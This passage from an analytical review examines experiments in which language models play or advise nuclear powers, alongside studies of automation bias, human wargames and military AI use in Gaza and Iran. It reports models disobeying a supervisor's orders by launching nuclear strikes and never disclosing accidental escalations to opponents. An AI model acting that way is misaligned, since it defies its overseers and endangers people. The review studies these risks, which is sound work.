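Rivera and colleagues compared models only with each other. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared them with 214 national-security experts, who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they changed when the researchers altered details of the scenario. Later authors sometimes make the stronger claim that the models were more aggressive than people.

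These models are now several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested twelve later models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, in simulated crises. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

### A nuclear crisis that someone has to win

The experiment that drew the most attention, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a far larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

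In each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing and predicted the other side's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 options described in words. Each option also had a numerical value that the models did not see. Complete surrender had a value of −95, a return to the positions before the crisis 0, a limited nuclear strike 450, and an all-out nuclear attack 1,000. The side whose option had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat to destroy cities had a value of 850 or 950, but it gained little territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. The models could see the territory change after every turn.

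The table shows how often each model reached four levels.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Limited nuclear use or higher (450 or more) | Threat against cities or higher (850 or more) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. Claude's 86% is twelve appearances and GPT-5.2's 64% is nine, a difference that could easily be chance. The 450 column also includes models that threatened cities but fired nothing, because those threats have higher numbers than a limited strike.

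GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, although the last column seems to show that it did so twice. Payne wrote an accident rule into the game. When a model chose an option at the nuclear levels, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to full nuclear war (1,000). According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war itself, but the main text and four other footnotes contradict this. Even so, the several tactical strikes it chose are already a nuclear war. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose instructions stated that failure to act first "means certain destruction".

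GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use far more often when a game had a deadline. It did so in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, and won six. Without a deadline, it did so in one of six appearances (17%) and lost all four of its games against other models. In one scenario, whichever side held more territory after turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It wrote that the risk of nuclear use was extreme but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

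The difference between games with and without deadlines is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of four games without a deadline and all eight games with one, leaving out the game in which it played itself. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, such as an imminent nuclear attack or a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

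The deadlines took away later turns in which a losing side might recover, but they did not give the models less time to think. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is dangerous because it hurries people. It is better evidence about leaders who believe this is their last chance to avoid defeat, which is a common reason for starting a war.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which they did 45 times out of about 650. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but his rules explain at least part of it. A side lost territory if it conceded more than its rival, and neither side gained if both conceded equally. One scenario also included a warning that backing down would drive allies away, and two others included a warning to the declining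 power that backing down would bring challenges from around the world. People playing by these rules might also have seldom conceded.

The models' handling of accidents is harder to dismiss. Accidental escalations happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew that it was one. Payne's program prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none ever did. Opponents might not have believed an explanation, but without one they generally took the accidents for deliberate aggression. If a government relied on such a model to draft its messages in a crisis, an accidental escalation could well lead to a deliberate one.

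### What the 95% figure refers to

Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of the scenarios. It later gives 95% as the share of games with nuclear signalling, which includes announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". It also says that GPT-5.2 made tactical strikes in 79% of its games, but that figure is for Gemini.

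The confusion about the 95% figure began in the paper. Payne writes in his results that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games. This matches the table, where GPT-5.2 failed to signal in one appearance, leaving 20 of 21 games. But in a later passage on the nuclear taboo, he writes that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use.

The appendix does not give the number of games with tactical use, but the other figures imply that between 16 and 20 of the 21 games (76% to 95%) reached the level of nuclear use. The upper limit is 20 because neither side went beyond signalling when GPT-5.2 played itself. The lower limit assumes that the appearances that stayed below nuclear use fell in the same games as often as possible. The second 95% is therefore possible but unconfirmed. The number of games in which a model actually fired a weapon may be lower, because Payne mentions three cases in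 which a model threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. He has put his full results online, so a reporter could have counted these games.

### Single questions about a crisis

Six months later, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a much larger test that found much less escalation. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to customers including the Pentagon. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 are about crises that could escalate, and the rest are about building nuclear weapons, stopping others from building them, and arms control. The researchers varied which country had to decide and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. This gave 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five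 times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the crisis scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have given 40%. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

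Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58% of answers), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%). It refused to cooperate on arms control in 69% of answers, while ERNIE, the model least inclined to nuclear threats, was among the most cooperative. Asked whether to build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. A model's answers about crises therefore do not show how it would advise on other nuclear questions.

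The share of answers that chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country was deciding. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' actual policies rather than bias, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and many answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The differences matter for the proposal by Peters of the Heritage Foundation that the Pentagon use AI to predict a rival's reactions. A high figure for North Korea might reflect how English-language writers describe the country, and reveal little about what its leader would do.

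An earlier test led by Jensen suggested the opposite. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, seven models answered questions about 400 diplomatic and military scenarios and were most aggressive when advising the United States or Britain. That test covered all kinds of escalation, so both results may be right.

The added pressure had a smaller effect. Some prompts included a statement that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This wording raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. GPT-5.2 had reacted far more strongly to a deadline in Payne's games.

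### Why the results differ so much

Some of the difference comes from counting games in one study and answers in the other. Each side in Payne's contest averaged about 16 turns per game. If a model chose to use nuclear weapons on 5% of its turns, it would do so at least once in 56% of 16-turn games, and at least one of two such models would do so in 81%.

Payne's appendix suggests that the share of turns with nuclear use was low. It lists 28 choices at the level of nuclear use or higher before the last turn of a game. Even if all 42 choices on the last turns were that high, the total would be 70 out of about 650, or 11%. By this measure, the models look much less prone to nuclear war than the headlines suggested. They still went further than in the benchmark. More than 40% of their choices were at some nuclear level, counting signals and threats, compared with 8 to 23% of the benchmark's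 answers.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the models' tasks. In the contest, each model played a leader who could gain territory by escalating and whose enemy would benefit if it held back. The benchmark had the model advise on a single question, with no enemy to respond and nothing to win.

A third experiment helps separate the role of adviser from the pressure to win. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models they were advising a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha's leaders expected to win. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would eliminate the other country and win the game at once, without any possibility of retaliation. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so the model made just one decision. The prompt contained nothing about civilians or morality.

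GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results can be put side by side.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | What it chose |
|---|---|
| Lead a country in a contest without a deadline | Nuclear use or higher in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Lead a country in a contest with a deadline | Nuclear use or higher in all 8 appearances |
| Advise a country on a single question | Nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |
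| Advise a country in a game that a launch is certain to win | Nuclear launch in 93 to 100% of answers |

The model was an adviser in both of the last two rows, so that role does not make a model restrained. The order to win and the lack of any downside to launching seem to matter more. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch almost every time, even when Alpha was far ahead and about to win anyway. Calling the exercise a game may also have had an effect. Touchent called it that because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike.

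Neither extreme is much like a real crisis. Any government that uses a nuclear weapon takes a risk, and most governments that ask for advice have an aim in mind. An officer who asks a chatbot how to win a battle before the enemy's reinforcements arrive has given it a goal and a deadline. Payne's games suggest that a model that had seemed cautious may stop being cautious under these conditions.

### Asking the same question again

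Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the options. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek the least, at 25%. On 24% of the crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, a model's answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

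Inconsistency can go unnoticed in a large organisation. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of its answers to a question. An evaluator who asks five times has a 59% chance of never seeing that answer. If twenty staff officers then ask the same question, there is an 88% chance that at least one will see it, and that officer will not know that most of the others got different advice.

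Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency alone does not make a model safe. These figures also don't show that people would be more consistent, since nobody has put the same questions to officials five times. But a commander usually finds out when two human advisers disagree, whereas someone who asks a chatbot once gets a single confident answer and can't see that it might answer differently another time.

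Part of the disagreement comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, so its answers vary much less. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which a model picks each word with the probability it has calculated for that word. A military user could set the temperature lower and get more agreement than they did. This would not help if the most likely answer is a bad one, or if a small change in the prompt's wording leads to a different answer.

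### Attempts to make models more cautious

Elbaum, a computer scientist, and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, tested whether users without technical skills could reduce escalation. They reran part of the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, starting each run from a calm world. In some runs they lowered the model's temperature. In others they asked the model to write its private thoughts before acting, either about balancing its aims against the risks or about ways to de-escalate.

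| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Thoughts on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Instructions of fewer than 50 words had a large effect. The eight countries took about six nuclear actions in ten runs without any change, and none with the de-escalation instruction. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of 8%.

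Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one starting situation, with ten runs for each change. Even with the best instruction, the countries still escalated somewhat by the end. If wording can make a model more cautious, it can presumably also make it less cautious, and staff under pressure may not write careful instructions.

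The scores also don't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. This matters because an adviser can be too restrained. In Payne's contest, GPT-5.2 lost every game against other models when there was no deadline, and Claude's written reasoning treated GPT-5.2's restraint as a weakness to exploit. The contest's scoring favoured the aggressive side, so these results are weak evidence about real wars. But a country under attack needs an adviser that can tell when to resist, and a lower escalation score cannot show whether a model can do that.

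In Touchent's experiment, the language of the prompt also affected how often some models recommended a launch. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing and could win only by launching, the rate hardly changed, from 97% to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate when Alpha was winning also fell, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Five models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

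A Claude model had translated the prompts, so the Japanese version might have differed subtly from the English. To check, Touchent gave Sonnet the English prompt and told it which language to write its analysis in. When Alpha was winning, Sonnet recommended a launch in 93% of runs with analysis in English and 37% with analysis in Japanese, a difference the translation cannot explain. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims, and Sonnet's Japanese answers did often mention lives and moral duty, which the prompt did not. But nobody outside Anthropic can check which texts the model learned from, and the word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 answers.

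Using Japanese is not a reliable safeguard, because changing the language can also make a model more likely to recommend a launch. French and Portuguese raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate from 53 to 100% in the same winning position. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in English but did so in 30% of the Portuguese runs. Even telling Sonnet in English to write its analysis in English raised its rate from 40 to 93%. Allies using the same model in different languages could get conflicting advice about the same crisis, and a safety test in English would not reveal the problem.

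### From experiments to real advice

US military planners already use Claude with the Maven targeting system every day, according to Computer Weekly. But that system has its own instructions, documents and tools, which may make Claude behave very differently from the public version. Jensen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system that an armed force would use.

Another difference is that the experiments make models choose from a fixed list of options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Most of the other "none of the above" answers combined or qualified the listed options. A model that cannot propose talks backed by a threat may choose the threat alone, and so appear more aggressive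 than it would in a conversation.

A model may also be imitating the books it learned from. Cold War strategists wrote a great deal about limited nuclear strikes, and Payne's fictional leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the setting cannot have determined their choices. That is fair, but the setting may still have made all three more likely to choose nuclear options. In a real crisis a model would work from current intelligence reports, and nobody knows whether that would make it more careful.

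The models change quickly. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5, and Touchent tested Sonnet 4.6. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and their developers have since released successors. A buyer can learn little about the next version from a figure such as GPT-5.2's 17%.

The finding that language models' choices depend on circumstances has held up better than any single figure, and it is better supported than the claim that the models are warlike. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues could not predict when their models would escalate, and since then small changes in scenario, deadline, country or language have kept producing large changes in what models choose. This makes it hard to approve a model for military use, because one that passes a test may behave differently in a crisis that the test did not cover.

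Finding out whether the models' advice is more dangerous than a human staff's requires asking both the same questions. Lamparth and colleagues did this for one crisis without nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to put their scenarios to experts too. Until someone does, nobody can say whether models that recommend a nuclear option 8% or 23% of the time do so more often than experienced officers would.

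## How people decide when machines advise them or carry out their threats

As far as the public knows, no state lets a language model decide whether to go to war. A model's advice does harm only when people act on it, so how often officials accept a recommendation matters at least as much as how often a model makes it. Officials may trust a machine's advice too much (automation bias), or they may ignore good advice (algorithm aversion), as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

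People may also face a rival whose software they do not understand or whose threats a computer will carry out.

### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a fictional AI system or human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

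People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI might make them rely on it more than no course would.

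The differences are small, though, and few participants were experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A changed answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds. That is hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, looked at good and bad advice separately and tested future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the comparison group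 in 9.0%, but these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%.

This is encouraging for armed forces, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and more of them were studying science or engineering. They also took part three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made many more people familiar with AI's mistakes. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but they could not separate the effect of West Point from the effect of the later date.

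The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) as when testing was still going on (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgment, but chance determined which advice was correct, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Trusting a description of an adviser's testing is sensible as long as the description is accurate. If the Pentagon waives a testing requirement and officers hear only that a system has passed review, the same habit will mislead them.

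Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that ignoring good advice was much more common than accepting bad advice. The 45% is probably far too high. Each of the 702 people played five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 1,560 easier rounds should have had AI advice. The researchers counted 1,592, close to that total, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The result for bad advice is more reliable because it counts only people who switched to a wrong answer.

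Better evidence of distrust may come from *Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that tested people's judgment on a close replica of a military targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the software's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. They distrusted it less, and considered its advice more carefully, when it explained its reasoning. Part of this apparent distrust may have been reluctance to kill many civilians, which people may also feel when a human analyst recommends the strike.

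These experiments are some evidence that officers do not simply accept whatever a machine tells them. They are weaker evidence about a real command post, partly because people in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, and people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. The Patriot crews of 2003 saw the machine's label first and had to find a reason to doubt it. The aircraft task also could not show whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, and no participant had a commander waiting for an answer.

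### Wargames with human players

In early 2023 CSIS tested whether a rival's AI makes experienced people more aggressive. Its researchers gave 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, an invented crisis between two nuclear powers over a small country allied with one of them. The players advised that country's ally. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew that the rival had AI but not how good it was or how the rival used it. The rival followed a script unknown to the players and escalated in every round.

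In the opening round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups put about the same amount of pressure on the rival overall, and more than 60% of each group combined different kinds of measures, such as diplomacy and military moves. But the informed group chose the mildest responses ten times and the uninformed group only four times. Players who did not know what the rival's AI could do preferred medium-strength moves that would test it. They also wanted more diplomatic contact, to make sure people on the other side understood them.

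The groups differed more clearly in the third round, after the rival had launched large conventional strikes. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes in return. Those who did not know about it responded more forcefully, though still without nuclear weapons. They argued that a strong response would make up for what they did not know and help end the fighting.

The CSIS games are too small to support the conclusion that AI is not inherently escalatory. With about fifteen players in each group, even a rise from 30% to 60% in the share choosing a forceful response would go undetected more than half the time. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not independent, and no one in the games received advice from AI. The games are mainly useful as a warning that secrecy about military AI may provoke stronger attacks once a war is under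 way.

Christopher Whyte, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, varied the players' own AI in two large simulations. According to VCU, the players, who were military and policy professionals, had either no AI, an AI system that supported their decisions, or one with authority to decide for itself. When AI was in charge, they hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it only helped with tactical matters, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without it.

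Optimists can take some comfort from this, because people who hesitate have more time to discover a mistake. But the players were most careful when AI was in charge, an arrangement that governments say they don't want. They seem to have been less wary of AI as an assistant, which is how armed forces use it. The unnoticed mistake in the intelligence report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 came from a chatbot used as an assistant.

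Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, has run games about AI and escalation for several years, with players on both sides. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, whose author played in one of the games, the capabilities in her scenario for May 2026 seemed futuristic when she began. The games are part of a wider programme, and the Hoover Institution says she runs some of them around the world to compare how people in different countries respond to a crisis.

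*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a crisis game with 580 players, some of whom had a cyber weapon that could attack the computers controlling the enemy's nuclear weapons. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), many players who had the weapon used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with the weapon also launched a nuclear attack.

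That shows that experienced people sometimes choose nuclear war in games too. It doesn't show whether they do so more or less often than language models, because the models faced different situations. A less obvious danger is that AI software that finds security flaws could give more governments a way into a rival's nuclear command system. Schneider's players were tempted to use such access when they had it in the game.

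RAND's 2020 wargame, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, put autonomous forces into a crisis in Asia, and their speed led to escalation the players had not intended. A single game can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how often it would happen.

Uncrewed weapons may also make it easier to avoid escalation, because nobody dies when an enemy shoots one down. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by having some groups of players lose a drone and others a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

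But governments may send drones to places where they would not risk a pilot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a drone is only a quarter as likely to cause escalation as losing a crewed aircraft, but that drones fly so many more risky missions that the enemy shoots down five times as many. The total risk of escalation then rises by a quarter. Lin-Greenberg's result concerns what happens after a loss, so it is of little use for estimating the total risk. It also concerns whether anyone was on board, so it would apply equally to a drone with no AI.

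### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might use automation to frighten an opponent. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because his opponent knows he can no longer swerve. A computer with orders to launch nuclear weapons could make a government's threat believable in the same way.

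Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public in 2023 and 2024, and then on members of parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the first version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. In a later version, he threatens to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft.

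Half of the 800 people in the 2023 survey read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. They also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

An explicit nuclear threat changed people's views even without automation. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, automated or not, and support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Automation added about 12 percentage points to the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat, and raised the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 11% to 20%.

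For the 2024 survey, the researchers removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let someone override it. The table shows what changed in each group when the explicit threat was automated.

| Group | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Opposition to defying it | Estimated chance of accidental use if NATO complies |
|---|---|---|---|
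| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear change | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |

The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to explain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether Putin or a computer would decide, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down to a machine. The difference may also be due to chance. On the full seven-point scale it was 0.18 points, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers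 compared the two threats on three questions, which made a chance finding more likely.

In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and the respondents more willing to back down. The 2023 survey supports both claims, but the 2024 survey clearly supports only the one about credibility, and the politicians' answers support only the one about backing down.

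Replacing a person who might refuse to launch with a machine makes a nuclear threat more credible, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Putin would carry out his threat in 30% of cases in which his officers reported a NATO attack. Suppose also that his sensors detect every real attack, but report a false one in 5% of crises in which NATO does not attack. The chance of nuclear use is then 30% if NATO attacks and 1.5% (30% of 5%) if it does not. A machine that always launches when the sensors report an attack raises these figures to 100% and 5%. Both more than triple because the machine removes the chance that Putin would refuse to act on a report, whether it is true or false.

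Backing down makes a government that faces such a threat safer only to the extent that the first figure is higher than the second. In the example, automation widens the difference from 28.5 to 95 percentage points, which makes backing down much more attractive. In the 2023 survey, however, automation raised people's estimates of the chance of nuclear use by similar amounts whether NATO defied Russia (12 points) or complied (13 points). By their own estimates, backing down reduced the risk by no more than it did without automation, yet more of them strongly opposed defying Russia. They may have been responding to how frightening the whole situation was.

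Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident can help the country making the threat. That is plausible if NATO expects Russia to switch the system off as soon as NATO gives in. If the system might stay on for months, NATO would have a strong reason to try to disable it, and the attempt could itself start a nuclear war.

In the surveys, respondents knew that the machine was on. A real government would have to prove that it was on and that it could not be secretly switched off again. A rival can see by satellite that missiles have left their bases, but not that a government has given up control of a computer program. An opponent who suspects a bluff would be less impressed than the respondents were. Explicit threats also worked against Russia in the 2023 survey by increasing British support for military spending and reducing support for nuclear disarmament, whether or not the threats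 were automated.

An invader's automated threat would use technology similar to the Soviet "dead hand", but its purpose would be to gain territory. The surveys give a government some reason to think that such a threat might work, but less reason to think that the government would keep control of the crisis.

### AI in the wars in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used several AI systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, including Gospel, which proposes targets, and Lavender, which searches large databases for suspected fighters. Arab News reports that analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of AI, because the first figure is a yearly average and the second is from the busiest days of a war, when Israel also had more analysts at work and more reason to look for targets.

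Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results. According to Computer Weekly, two sources told the *Washington Post* that a rule requiring two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction was dropped at the start of the war. A soldier said his colleagues had halved the checking and sometimes skipped it. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to approve a Lavender target were probably wrong. They think the system's results depended on how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

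In both accounts, commanders bear much of the responsibility. If a commander lowers the standard of proof, an officer who follows the new procedure may approve many bad targets without trusting the machine any more than he should. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that orders to trust software too much could do harm even if the people using it have no automation bias.

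Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in the 2026 war with Iran, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", which he did not name, to process large amounts of data. He said the tools had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Military sources told the *Washington Post* that AI had sped up battle planning, which used to take weeks, so that staff could do it during the fighting, and that this pace had made it harder for Iran to strike back. All these claims come from the side that used the tools.

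With more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, a single officer making every "final decision" without sleeping would have had less than three minutes for each. Twenty officers sharing the work would have had almost an hour per target. The US military has not published how many people approved targets or how long they took, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the checks were. AI can also reduce the number of people available to check targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, about twenty people in an American army corps used Maven before the war to match the performance of a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

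During the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in that strike, so the case doesn't show whether AI chose the wrong target. To find out, investigators would need to know where the target came from, how old the information was and who had checked it.

The two wars show that AI can greatly increase the speed and number of strikes once leaders have decided to fight, but not that it caused either war. The war in Gaza followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. For Iran, the important evidence would be what American and Israeli leaders heard before they decided to attack. If planners told them that AI would make the campaign quick, and this persuaded them to attack, then AI helped cause the war even if every program worked perfectly. No public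 record shows that this happened.

It is just as hard to show that AI made the wars spread. Fighting spread from Gaza to Lebanon, but Hezbollah began firing at Israeli positions on 8 October 2023, too early to be responding to months of AI-assisted bombing. In Iran, faster strikes could have limited the war by destroying launchers before they fired, or widened it by making Iranian commanders hurry to use the ones they had left, and there is no comparable slower campaign to show which happened.

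Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI may make people more willing to use force because they feel less responsible for mistakes. One Israeli soldier said he trusted a statistical system more because it did its work "coldly". This could matter before a war as well as during it. But participants in *Black Box Warfare* became more reluctant to follow the software when more civilians were at risk, so Schwarz's explanation may fit some people and institutions better than others.

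### Wars and near-wars that began with a machine's advice

No public evidence shows that advice from AI has started a war. The closest recent case is the abandoned operation to board the Chinese ship, though boarding it would not in itself have been a war.

An older case came closer to nuclear war, though it involved much simpler software than modern AI. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of a surprise US nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how Soviet officials gave it mainly information that fitted their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on higher alert in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

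Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Soviet leaders already suspected an attack, and their officials chose the program's data, but the program made their suspicion look like the result of a calculation. A modern language model could do the same for a government whose staff give the model one-sided reports, and its writing would be more persuasive.

The main American account of VRYAN's role is a secret 1990 report to the president, which the US government did not release until 2015. If AI advice has pushed a government towards war in the past few years, the public may not learn of it for decades.

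## What happens in a crisis when both sides automate

VRYAN was dangerous because its results gave Soviet leaders more reason to expect an American attack. A government that expects an attack may strike first, and a rival that sees this coming may strike even sooner. Military AI can change how much damage each side would suffer in such a war and how likely each side thinks an attack is. A country that buys automated defences for good reasons may therefore frighten its rival and end up in more danger.

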